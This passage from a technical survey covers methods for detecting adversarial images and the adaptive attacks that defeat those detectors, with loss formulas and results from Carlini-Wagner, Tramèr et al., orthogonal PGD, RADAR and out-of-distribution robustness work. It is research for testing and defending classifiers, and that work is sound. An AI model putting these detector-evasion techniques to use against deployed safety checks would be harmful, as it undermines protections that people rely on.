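Gong and colleagues instead trained a separate network to recognize adversarial images from their pixels. They then used a gradient-based attack to alter the adversarial images again, this time to fool the detector, and it still caught all of them. But when they ran the same attack on clean images, the detector flagged at least 99% of those too. The attack was probably leaving the pattern that the detector had learned to recognize, so the attack's failure was weak evidence that the detector was hard to evade.

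Carlini and Wagner used images from their own attack to train both detectors, the "adversarial" class that Grosse and colleagues added to a classifier and the separate network. On MNIST, the extra class caught 98.5% of new images from the same fixed attack, and the separate network was 98% accurate. The white-box attack then succeeded on every image against both detectors. It needed the function G only for the separate network, because the other classifier already had an "adversarial" class.

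On CIFAR-10, the detectors failed even against the fixed attack, flagging 40% of clean images when set to catch 70% of adversarial ones. Carlini and Wagner write that neither original paper claimed to work on CIFAR-10, but Gong and colleagues reported at least 99% accuracy there against images made with the gradient sign method. Grosse and colleagues later added a note accepting that attacks based on optimization defeat their method, but pointing out that such attacks take more computation.

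Keeping the parameters secret didn't help much either. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half, trained a network with an extra class on each half, and attacked one using only images made to fool the other. The attack worked 98% of the time, the same rate as against ordinary networks, and the changes to the images only had to be 4% larger. The result was the same for Gong and colleagues' detector.

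### The Metzen detector

Carlini and Wagner also rebuilt the detector subnetwork of Metzen and colleagues, which reads a classifier's internal activations. On CIFAR-10 it caught 99% of images from simple attacks such as the gradient sign method. Against the fixed Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version they could train caught 81% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 28% of clean ones. Its accuracy on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images was therefore 76.5%. Metzen and colleagues had reported over 90% against attacks that fooled the classifier about as often.

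Carlini and Wagner blame the weakness of the earlier attacks. But they also found the detector very hard to train, even after trying different optimizers and settings, so a better-trained version might have done somewhat better. Metzen and colleagues had a similar problem with one of their ImageNet detectors.

Better training against the fixed attack would probably not have protected the detector from the white-box attack, which used G and evaded it completely. The mean L2 distortion (the average size of the changes) rose 34%, from 0.169 for the classifier alone to 0.227 with the detector, but the altered photographs still looked the same as the originals.

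Carlini and Wagner describe training the detector on a fixed set of adversarial images. They don't mention the hardened version, which Metzen and colleagues trained on attacks that changed as the detector improved. We therefore can't infer from their result how much that training would have helped against the stronger attack.

They also tested an attacker who knew the classifier but not the detector's parameters. This attacker trained a substitute detector on different data and made images that evaded it. With κ at its lowest setting, 84% of these images also evaded the real detector. Raising κ brought the rate to 98% but increased distortion by 28%. These figures are for MNIST. Carlini and Wagner note that the detector's inventors claimed robustness only for CIFAR-10, but give no comparable rate for that dataset.

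### Principal components and the borders of digits

*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes a detector that checks the image itself for traces of an attack. The detector uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of images varies and orders them from most variation to least. It measures how far an image goes in each direction and divides by the usual variation in that direction. Adversarial images tend to have unusually large values in the later directions, where ordinary images hardly vary.

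This detector had an AUROC of 100% against gradient sign images on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Every gradient sign image on MNIST had a score more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average for clean images. Against an iterative attack, the AUROC was 100% on MNIST and about 93% on the other two datasets. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade the detector by adding a penalty for abnormal scores to the attack. They could not make any adversarial MNIST digits this way, and they failed with 92% of CIFAR-10 images.

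Carlini and Wagner traced the distance of 10 billion standard deviations to how MNIST was made. Its creators centred each digit on a larger black square, so the pixels around the border are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 of the 784 components consist mostly of these pixels and together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation. An ordinary attack makes some border pixels slightly grey, and the detector divides this small change by a number very close to zero. A rule that rejected digits with grey borders would have detected these attacks about as well.

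The attacker can evade the detector by leaving the late components unchanged. Carlini and Wagner found adversarial digits by searching only the early components. Hendrycks and Gimpel's own attempt to evade it may have failed because it changed pixels in steps of 1/255, which is far larger than the normal variation in the last components.

On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean images and those from their fixed attack. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported an AUROC of 93% on that dataset, but for a different attack, which ran until the target class had a probability above 50%. The success on MNIST thus came from an artefact of the dataset rather than a general property of adversarial images.

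Grosse and colleagues noticed another artefact in a dataset of Android apps whose features are all 0 or 1. A gradient sign attack turns these features into fractions, so the attack is trivial to detect on this dataset.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal proposed keeping attackers away from the late components by training a classifier only on the early ones. Carlini and Wagner counted this among the ten, although it is a hardened classifier rather than a detector. They trained 26 versions on MNIST. The version using only 25 components was nearly three times as hard to fool as the one using all 784, but was still easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional network. Putting the same restriction in front of a convolutional network didn't help at all.

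*Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (Li and Li, 2016) analyzed the activations of successive layers instead of the pixels. Each layer had a simple classifier, and an image had to pass all of them. This cascade detected more than 85% of adversarial images in its original test. In Carlini and Wagner's retest with their fixed attack, the first stage caught 62% of adversarial digits and wrongly flagged 37% of clean ones.

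False alarms like these add up in a cascade. If five stages each flagged 37% of clean images independently, together they would flag 90%. The cascade flagged 92% of clean digits and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Li and Li had tested the cascade on ImageNet, which the retest didn't cover. However, Carlini and Wagner point to evidence that ImageNet classifiers are even easier to attack.

### Comparing distributions

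Grosse and colleagues also proposed a test for whole batches of images. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between two sets in the average value of any function from a chosen family. On MNIST, 50 gradient sign images or 100 saliency map images were enough to distinguish an adversarial batch from clean data in all 200 trials.

They argued that such a test can't fail if the batch is large enough. They reasoned that adversarial images must come from a different distribution than the training images, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. But the defender can't tell from this argument how many images are enough. Carlini and Wagner's fixed attack went undetected in batches of 100 digits, and on CIFAR-10 even 10,000 images were too few to detect it.

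Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, instead checked whether a single image resembles training images of its predicted class. They used the classifier's last-layer features f(x) to calculate a score called a kernel density:

density(x) = average over i of exp(−‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

The average covers all training images xᵢ with the predicted label, and σ sets how close an image must be to count. Feinman and colleagues expected an attack to push an image across the class boundary without moving it close to real examples of the new class, so they treated a low density as suspicious. But in their MNIST example, the density for the wrong class kept rising as the attack continued.

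On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that the density was higher for the adversarial image than for the original 80% of the time. Their attack had made no attempt to raise it. The method did detect the fixed attack on MNIST, so there they added a second loss:

ℓ₂(x′) = max(−log density(x′) − m, 0)

They set m to the median of −log density over the training images, so the loss is zero once the altered image has a higher density than half of them. The attack first found an ordinary adversarial digit, then adjusted it until the detector accepted it. This worked, but the mean distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing the changes. An attacker who had only 5% of the training data, none of it used by the defender, succeeded with the same distortion.

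### Blurring and dropout

Li and Li also suggested blurring each image before classifying it, by replacing every pixel with the average of a 3 × 3 patch. This defeated 80% of the low-confidence adversarial images from the fixed attack, and an attacker who didn't know about the blur needed about three times the distortion to overcome it. But averaging neighbouring pixels is equivalent to adding a convolutional layer, so Carlini and Wagner could attack the blur and the classifier as one network. This attack needed no more distortion than attacking the classifier without the blur.

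An attacker can't include a defence in the network so easily if it changes at random. Feinman and colleagues used dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units. Dropout normally serves to improve training, but they left it on afterwards and ran the network 50 times on each image. If p is the list of class probabilities from one run, their uncertainty score is:

U(x) = average of ‖p‖² − ‖average of p‖²

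Suppose there are two classes, and half the runs give probabilities of (1, 0) while the others give (0, 1). The average of ‖p‖² is 1. The average of p is (0.5, 0.5), which has a squared length of 0.5, so U is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If every run gives (0.1, 0.9), U is zero, even if the answer is wrong. The detector relies on the network's outputs varying more between runs for adversarial images than for clean ones.

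It did well against fixed attacks. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, it caught 96% of gradient sign and saliency map images with less than 1% false positives. Against their own attack, it caught 75% of MNIST images and 95% of CIFAR-10 images, so unlike most of the detectors, it worked better on photographs than on digits.

For their first white-box attack, Carlini and Wagner used a version of G in which the extra class had the value (1 + U(x) − τ) times the largest logit, where τ is the detection threshold. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images, but they found a fault in the attack that could have made the detector seem more robust than it was. The score U depends on probabilities, which hardly change while the network is confident, so no single value of c suited the whole search.

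They then dropped U from the attack altogether. They made K copies of the network, each with a different fixed set of units switched off, and added up the ordinary attack losses:

ℓ′(x′) = ℓ₁(x′) + … + ℓ_K(x′)

If all the copies give the target class a clear lead, a new random copy will probably predict that class too. The detector then gets consistent predictions and accepts the image. Each loss uses logits, so the search no longer gets stuck. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

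But the attack needed much larger changes to the images. The mean distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner explain that an attacker who can't predict which units dropout will turn off has to fool networks that weren't available during the search, much like an attacker who doesn't know the parameters. On CIFAR-10, fooling an unseen network already takes about four times the usual distortion, so knowing the parameters gave the attacker little advantage. On MNIST, 90% of the images made for one dropout network also fooled another trained on different data, and 15% more distortion raised this to 98%.

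Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken, and the most promising direction for further work. Even so, they could see no change in the altered CIFAR-10 photographs.

### How much the attacker had to change

The table gives the mean L2 distortion for the white-box attacks where Carlini and Wagner report it. The last column converts this distortion into a typical change per colour or grey value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

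| Defence | Images | Without defence | With defence | Typical change with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 21 |
| Separate network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 21 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 35 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 34 |
| Detector subnetwork | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 1.0 |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.22 | 1.1 | 5.1 |

A typical change of five levels is hard to see in a photograph, so even after a fivefold increase the attacker's changes were still well short of visible. On MNIST, where attacks already need much larger changes, less than doubling them made them almost visible. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) cites kernel density and dropout uncertainty together as the most robust of ten defences, but for kernel density this is true only on MNIST.

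Visibility also matters for attackers who don't know the parameters. Against Grosse and colleagues' extra class, they needed a mean distortion of 5.3 on MNIST, well above the 3.81 at which Carlini and Wagner thought people would start to notice. But attacking an ordinary network this way already took 5.1, so the detector added only 0.2.

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt seven of the ten defences because the code was not available, and some of the rebuilt versions may have been weaker than the originals. They also tested kernel density and dropout uncertainty separately, although Feinman and colleagues had designed them to work together and expected uncertainty to catch some images that density would miss. The combined detector had an AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST. An attacker would have to pass both checks with the same image, which could require more distortion than passing either alone.

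Carlini and Wagner tested only ten detectors, so their study can't rule out one that works. They conclude only that no known property inherently separates adversarial images from ordinary ones. The table shows how much distortion their attacks needed, and a better attack might need less distortion.

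## Later attacks on detectors and attempts to harden them

By 2020 most papers that proposed a defence also tested it with an adaptive attack, but many of those attacks were weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen defences they examined from leading machine learning conferences, although nearly all had done well in the adaptive tests in their original papers. The original researchers confirmed the results for twelve of the thirteen.

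### Four image detectors retested

Four of the thirteen defences could reject altered images. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann had built theirs on the idea that random noise disturbs adversarial images more than clean ones. It compares the predicted class y with every other class i, and measures how far the lead of y falls when noise is added to the image:

fall = [z_y(x) − z_i(x)] − average of [z_y(x + noise) − z_i(x + noise)]

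Suppose the lead on a clean truck photograph drops from 4 to 3, a fall of 1. The lead on a PGD image might drop from 15 to 5, a fall of 10, and the lead on a Carlini-Wagner image from 0.5 to −3, a fall of 3.5. A threshold of 2 would then flag both attacks but not the clean photograph.

In their adaptive attack, Roth and colleagues ran PGD on many noisy copies of the image at once, so that the wrong label would survive the noise. But PGD still pushes the wrong class's lead abnormally high, and a large lead has further to fall. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a clean image x_t from another class and made the altered image copy its logits:

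minimize ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

The altered image then has a lead of ordinary size. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the original paper claimed 71.4% detection, this attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector flagged only 17% of the images. A version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise flagged 10%, because it needed looser thresholds to keep the same false alarm rate. When the attack also averaged the logit-matching loss over noisy copies of each image, the detector flagged none of them. Tramèr and colleagues think logit matching would probably fail against a classifier trained on adversarial images, but they did not test this.

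Hu and colleagues (2019) accepted an image only if random noise barely changed its class probabilities and a gradient attack could change its label within a set number of steps. Ordinary images pass both checks because they are stable under random noise but easy to attack. An adversarial image that is stable under noise usually lies so deep inside the wrong class that changing its label again takes too many steps.

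The detector's original adaptive attack added up four loss terms, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the term for fooling the classifier outweighed the others. The code also used the raw gradient instead of its sign, which made the steps tiny whenever the classifier was confident. Their retest dropped the combined loss and ran ordinary PGD for 100 steps to get a confident wrong answer, then searched the straight line between the original and altered images for a point that passed both of the detector's checks. The search moved towards the original if a point lay too deep in the wrong class, and away from it if noise changed the probabilities too much. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the attacks. The detector's second check ran the same faulty attack code, so a corrected version of the detector might have done better.

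Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) proposed a much more complicated system of three networks, with a detector that rejects unusual class probabilities. Only one of the four terms in its class scores mattered. An attack on that term alone, which ignored the detector, pushed accuracy below 5%, and the detector caught 10% of the attacks on CIFAR-10. A second attack, which copied the internal features of a clean image from another class, succeeded every time.

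The detector by Yin, Kolouri and Rohde (2020) held up best, and Tramèr and colleagues had at first expected it to resist their attacks. It uses a separate detector for each class, trained on adversarial images to reject altered pictures of other classes. If an ordinary classifier labels an image "dog", the image passes only if the dog detector accepts it. The original adaptive attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. That could easily be the cat detector's score, and raising it doesn't help the image pass if the classifier labeled it "dog".

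Tramèr and colleagues chose a wrong class in advance, fooled the classifier by a small margin, and then raised only that class's detector score. They repeated this for all nine wrong classes and kept the best result. With perturbations of up to 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate, robust accuracy (the share of images on which the attack fails) fell from 30% to 11%. In another version of the defense, where the detectors replace the classifier and the highest score decides the label, it fell from 55% to 37%. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the attack ten times lowered robust accuracy by only about one more point, so some of the protection was probably real. Still, ordinary training on adversarial images gives a classifier higher robust accuracy without detectors.

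### Why adding two losses can fail

PGD's projection keeps the image within the perturbation budget, so fooling the classifier is the only goal left to optimize. A detector adds another condition, which no simple projection can enforce, so attackers usually add the two losses together:

total loss = L_cls(x′, t) + λ · g(x′)

L_cls is small when the classifier gives the target class t a high probability, g is the detector's score, and the attacker chooses the weight λ. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) call the typical failure perturbation waste. If λ is too large, the attack keeps lowering the detector's score long after the image would pass, while the classifier still gives the correct label. If λ is too small, the attack keeps making the classifier more confident in the wrong class while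 the detector still flags the image. Kalita and Singh's attack on the consistency score failed in much the same way at its highest weight.

A good weight can be hard to find even for a single step. Take an image with two pixels. Let a = (10, −2) be the direction that best fools the classifier and b = (−1, 1) the direction that best fools the detector. The combined step is a + λb, where λ is the weight. With λ = 1, the step is (9, −1), almost the same as a. Its dot product with b is −10, so it makes the detector more likely to flag the image. With λ = 20, the step is (−10, 18), which helps against the detector but moves the image away from the target class. Only weights between 6 and about 8.7 make progress on both goals. Both gradients change after the step, and so does the range of useful weights. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that in the worst case no single weight works for the whole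 search.

### Selective and orthogonal steps

Bryniarski and colleagues proposed two attacks that don't need a weight. In selective gradient descent, each step lowers only L_cls if the classifier doesn't yet output the target class, and only g once it does. The attack therefore doesn't try to make the classifier more confident in the wrong answer than necessary. Carlini and Wagner's function G also worked on one obstacle at a time.

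When a and b conflict, however, a step against the detector can undo the previous step against the classifier, and the search may go back and forth. The orthogonal version therefore removes the part of each step that affects the other goal. A step against the classifier becomes:

a_⊥ = a − ((a · b) / ‖b‖²) · b

In the example, a · b is −12 and ‖b‖² is 2, so a_⊥ = (10, −2) + 6 · (−1, 1) = (4, 4). This direction is perpendicular to b, so a small enough step hardly changes the detector's score. The step still moves the image towards the target class, but only slightly more than half as fast as a step of the same length along a.

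Bryniarski and colleagues tried the attacks on four detectors that nobody had yet broken:

- Honeypot trains deliberate weaknesses into the classifier, and flags images whose activations resemble those that the weaknesses produce.
- Dense Layer Analysis trains a network on the classifier's activations, much as Metzen and colleagues did.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier, which first transforms the image.
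- SPAM uses statistics of the differences between neighbouring pixels, borrowed from steganalysis.

The attacker had to make the classifier predict a randomly chosen wrong class without the detector flagging the input. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded with the detector set to a false positive rate of 5%, then 50%. The original papers' success rates are for their own strongest attacks.

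| Detector | Original paper, ε = 0.01 | Orthogonal, ε = 0.01 | Selective, ε = 0.01 | Orthogonal, ε = 8/255 | Selective, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2 | 100 / 93 | 99.8 / 50.5 | 100 / 92 | 99.6 / 62.8 |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13 | 37.4 / 16.3 | 83 / 44.1 | 100 / 71.8 | 100 / 86.5 |
| SID | at most 9 | 93.1 / 76.6 | 91.1 / 49.1 | 100 / 98.4 | 100 / 88.6 |
| SPAM | 3 | 98.8 / 54 | not tested | 100 / 62 | not tested |

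With a perturbation budget of ε = 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate, the orthogonal attack always succeeded against all four detectors, reducing their detection rate to zero. The paper's abstract gives this result without the budget. At ε = 0.01, about two and a half brightness levels, Dense Layer Analysis still stopped 17% of selective attacks and 63% of orthogonal ones. Testing only the orthogonal attack at that budget would have made the detector seem much stronger than it was.

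The SPAM result is less direct than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt the detector, replacing its original ensemble of classifiers with a small neural network to test the pixel statistics themselves. For Honeypot and Dense Layer Analysis, they used the original authors' trained models, and those authors confirmed that the attacks worked.

### Training the detector against the stronger attacks

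If an attack can find images that evade a detector, a defender can train the detector on those images, as Metzen and colleagues did in 2017. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, repeated the idea with the orthogonal attack and much larger detectors. Their method, RADAR, is a minimax problem, in which the defender minimizes a loss that the attacker maximizes:

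minimize over φ: average over (x, y) of max over δ of [ L_cls(f(x + δ), y) + L_det(g_φ(x + δ), adversarial) ]

Here f is the classifier, φ is the detector's parameters, and δ is a change within the budget. L_det is large when the detector accepts the altered image as clean, so the attacker looks for a δ that fools both networks. The defender then keeps the classifier fixed and adjusts φ so that the detector flags that image.

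RADAR uses the orthogonal attack to approximate the inner maximum, which can't be computed exactly. For each batch of clean images, it makes an adversarial copy of every image and updates the detector on the clean and adversarial images together. Each detector is a full VGG or ResNet network with two outputs, and it takes the image as input rather than the classifier's activations.

Before RADAR, the detectors had trained only on images from ordinary PGD. They had an AUROC of 1.00 against PGD, but nearly all scored close to zero against the orthogonal attack. The table shows how RADAR changed the averages over six detectors at a budget of 16/255. The success rates are at a 5% false positive rate.

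| Orthogonal attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ImageNet, 50 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before RADAR | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AUROC after RADAR | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Attack success before | 84% | 98% | 98% |
| Attack success after | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The selective attack, which RADAR had not used in training, did no better than 6% against any of the detectors. The detectors also worked when the attacker targeted a classifier they had not been trained with, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in most cases.

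There are signs that the attacks behind these results weren't as strong as they could be. As Lapid and colleagues increased the perturbation budget, their attacks generally succeeded less often. At some smaller budgets, the orthogonal attack got past the detector up to 17% of the time. Every image allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so the best possible attack can't get worse as the budget grows. The near-zero success rates at 16/255 therefore probably understate what an attacker could do.

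The step size may be part of the problem. Lapid and colleagues report a step size of 0.03, which is nearly half their budget of 16/255 and three times the budget of 0.01 that they use in a comparison with other detectors. If they kept the same step size for that comparison, every full step would have overshot the allowed range. Metzen and colleagues had found that their own adaptive attack worked only with small steps.

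Lapid and colleagues also show that the attacker's loss, which used to drop to zero within a few steps, now levels off at a much higher value. They take this as evidence that the detector has become harder to fool. But the loss would also level off if the attacker's search got stuck, even if images that evade the detector existed nearby. In their comparison, RADAR has a "robust accuracy" of 99.8% at 8/255, while Honeypot, Dense Layer Analysis and SID have 0%. The 99.8% must be the share of attacks that failed, since no CIFAR-10 classifier in the paper was more than 94.21% accurate, even on clean images. RADAR's figures come only from attacks that Lapid and colleagues ran themselves, using methods designed before RADAR existed. Bryniarski and colleagues had warned against applying their attack to new defences without adapting it.

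### Following an image through the network

A different response is to look for a signal that's harder to imitate. Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, use the fact that each block of a residual network adds something to its input:

x_{m+1} = x_m + r_m(x_m)

The network can thus be seen as moving an image through space one step at a time, with r_m as the step taken in block m. An adversarial image starts close to clean images of its true class and ends among those of another, so at least one of its steps must differ from those of clean images in its true class. For each block, the detector records the average squared value of the step's components and the cosine between the step and a vector of ones. For a step of (3, −1), these are 5 and 0.45. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees,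 then uses these numbers to classify the image as clean or adversarial.

Karkar and colleagues also trained some networks to make the steps as small as possible while still classifying correctly. They argue that this makes the paths of clean images more alike, and prove a version of the claim under strong assumptions about the data and the solution that training finds. The proof concerns the regularity of the steps and doesn't guarantee that an adversarial image will take a noticeably different path.

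On CIFAR-10, with an ordinary 110-layer ResNet and the same attack for training and testing, the detector's accuracy ranged from 88.9% to almost 100%, with false positive rates from 0.1% to 6.3%. When the detector was trained only on gradient sign images, its accuracy on other attacks ranged from 85.1% to 96.0%, with false positive rates from 5.6% to 8.1%. It generalized less well on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, was only 73.3%.

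They then tried two adaptive attacks, both starting from Carlini-Wagner images that fooled the classifier but set off the detector. One had access only to the combined system's outputs and used up to 10,000 queries per run to search for a nearby image that kept the wrong label without being flagged. It succeeded for 16.5% of images on the ordinary network and 6.8% on the network trained to take small steps. For a detector based on the Mahalanobis score, the rates were 25.7% and 12.9%.

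The other attack knew which features the detector used. It first searched for a list of features z* that the random forest would accept, then changed the image to minimize:

−L_cls(x′, y) + c₁ · ‖D(x′) − z*‖ + c₂ · ‖x′ − x‖

D(x′) is the image's own list of features. This attack got 14% of the detected images past the detector on the network trained to take small steps. Since the detector had originally caught nearly all the adversarial images, Karkar and colleagues conclude that detection fell to 85% at worst. That figure excludes the ordinary network, where the query attack would have lowered detection to about 82%.

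Both attacks had limits. The random forest has no gradient, and Karkar and colleagues say that an attack designed for random forests would probably do better. The formula also adds several losses with fixed weights, an approach that Bryniarski and colleagues had found unreliable. An attacker could instead take z* from a clean image of the target class, much as Tramèr and colleagues copied logits and features. The random forest would usually accept those features, and the attacker would not need to search for them separately. However, the attacks targeted a single random forest, while the best version of the detector combines a forest for all classes with one for each predicted class and could be harder to evade.

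### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers differ in how rigorously they test their detectors. MACS (2025) was tested only with attacks on the classifier. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which describes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, reports a much more demanding test in which the attacker had complete knowledge of the classifier and the detector. The attack used smooth approximations for steps in the detector's calculation that blocked the gradient, and it optimized for both a wrong label and a low detector score.

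At 5% false positives, the detector on its own kept a robust accuracy of only 20.7% to 23.4% across three different weights between the two goals, so the choice among those weights made little difference. An orthogonal or selective attack might have lowered the accuracy further. *A Few Large Shifts* also tests a gradient-free attack with 1,000 queries per image at 8/255. That attack targets only the classifier's output, so it can reveal misleading gradients in the classifier, but it doesn't try to evade the detector.

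Other new papers try to make detectors work on attacks or networks they weren't trained on. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on PGD images and reports strong results on four other kinds of attack, including Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack. This would improve on the early detector subnetworks. *GraphRectify* (2026) transfers a detector built on one network's activations to another network. Both papers include attacks aimed at the detector as well as the classifier, but, as with *A Few Large Shifts*, the authors ran the tests themselves.

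Good transfer between fixed attacks is weak evidence that a detector will withstand an attacker who targets it. *Learning to Verify* (2026) argues that researchers should attack each detector directly, check that the altered images stay within the perturbation budget, and report how often the attack succeeds. Otherwise, a detector can appear robust only because the attack was weak.

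## Images from unknown classes perturbed to pass as familiar

An attacker who starts with an image of an unknown class has an easier task than one who wants a familiar image misclassified. Any label the classifier gives the unknown image is already wrong, so the attacker only has to lower the image's suspicion score until the detector accepts it, without balancing a second loss for fooling the classifier.

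### Two attacks on an OOD detector

Suppose the detector rejects an image x when its suspicion score s(x) is above a threshold. An attacker with a perturbation budget of ε can then do two things:

OOD image: minimize s(x + δ) with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Familiar image: maximize s(x + δ) with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

PGD can make a detector accept an unfamiliar image or, with the sign of each step reversed, reject a familiar one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, call these the outlier attack and the inlier attack, and illustrate them with traffic signs. In the outlier attack, an attacker slightly alters a picture of a mailbox so that the detector accepts it and the classifier labels it "stop sign", and the system reacts to a sign that isn't there. In the inlier attack, the detector rejects a real stop sign and the system fails to react to it. If the system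 passes rejected images to a person, an attacker could also use inlier attacks to overwhelm that person with false alarms.

AUROC compares familiar images with OOD images, so it depends heavily on which of them the attacker altered. Suppose a familiar image has a suspicion score of 2, an OOD image has a score of 5, and an attack can move any score by 2. If the attacker alters only one of the images, the scores end up 1 apart and the OOD image's is still higher. If the attacker alters both, the scores become 4 and 3, and the OOD image now looks more familiar. AUROC can therefore be far lower when both sides are attacked than when only one is.

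### Training on perturbed outliers

Chen and colleagues attacked both OOD and familiar images, using ten PGD steps and a perturbation budget of only 1/255. For softmax-based scores, their attack concentrated the class probabilities of OOD images on any one class as much as possible and made those of familiar images as even as possible.

They also proposed a defence called ALOE, which combines adversarial training (training on images perturbed to raise the loss) with outlier exposure, where the classifier learns to give sample outliers an even split of probabilities. For familiar images x with labels y and outliers x′, ALOE minimizes:

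average of max over δ of [ −log p_y(x + δ) ] + λ · average of max over δ of [ −(1/K) · (log p₁(x′ + δ) + … + log p_K(x′ + δ)) ]

Each maximum is over changes within the budget, and λ was 0.5. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web images. The table shows the AUROC of MSP, in percent, averaged over six OOD sets.

| Training | Images perturbed in training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
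|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 91.6 | 10.3 | 71.9 | 2.4 |
| Outlier exposure | None | 98.5 | 25.1 | 87.7 | 2.9 |
| Adversarial training | Familiar | 87.2 | 66.7 | 71.8 | 41.3 |
| Adversarial training with outlier exposure | Familiar | 97.8 | 78.4 | 84.6 | 53.8 |
| ALOE | Familiar and outliers | 98.3 | 91.3 | 83.7 | 61.2 |

Outlier exposure worked very well on clean images but was nearly useless under attack, even though the attack changed no pixel by more than one brightness level. Perturbing the outliers as well as the familiar images during training, as ALOE does, raised the AUROC under attack on CIFAR-10 from 78.4% to 91.3%. ALOE only slightly lowered classification accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, from 94.1% with ordinary training to 93.9%, but on CIFAR-100 accuracy fell from 75.3% to 71.6%.

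Despite an AUROC of 91.3%, ALOE still accepted 54% of attacked OOD images on CIFAR-10, compared with 5% of clean ones, when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, its AUROC was 75.5%.

These attacks may also have been weaker than necessary. At a budget of 1/255, each step was as large as the whole budget, so the search was very coarse. Combining ALOE with ODIN raised the AUROC under attack on CIFAR-10 slightly, to 92.7%, but the attack used the ordinary class probabilities and left out ODIN's temperature and its extra change to the image. An attack on the complete ODIN score might have removed that gain.

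A detector that resists both attacks isn't meant to catch ordinary adversarial images. Chen and colleagues argue that a slightly altered image of a truck still shows a truck, so an OOD detector should accept it even if the classifier now labels it "cat". When they attacked only the classifier at 1/255, the detectors rejected 4% to 13% of the altered CIFAR-10 images, at thresholds that reject 5% of clean ones. A defender would need some other protection against wrong labels on familiar images.

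### The 2022 retest

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, objected that earlier tests had used small budgets, attacked only one side, or attacked the classifier instead of the detector. They retested several defences at 8/255 with PGD aimed at the detection score. They attacked familiar images alone, OOD images alone, and then both. These are AUROCs in percent for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight OOD sets:

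| Detector | Clean | Familiar attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, MSP | 97.5 | 44.8 | 17.2 | 0.2 |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| ATOM | 98.3 | 15.6 | 44.7 | 6.7 |
| OSAD, OpenMax | 82.7 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 25.1 |
| ALOE, MSP | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 82.1 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 41.5 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

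ATOM trains on the outliers that look most familiar to the network. OSAD adds layers that remove noise from the features, and HAT is a form of adversarial training designed to lose less accuracy. OpenMax scores inputs by recalibrating the logits. ATD is Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own defence.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that almost all earlier defences do worse than guessing when both sides are attacked, but HAT, OSAD and ALOE all stayed above 50% when only one side was attacked. They note that attacking both sides effectively doubles the budget, and say in an appendix that attacking one side is the more reasonable test in practice. Results on that test are still poor. ATOM, which aims to resist only the outlier attack, fell below chance under that attack on CIFAR-10.

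OSAD shows that a detector can look more robust than it is when the attack targets the classifier instead of the detection score. Its original tests attacked the classifier. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated that kind of attack, the detector's AUROC was 81.3%, only slightly lower than on clean images. It fell to 54.4% when they attacked the detection score instead.

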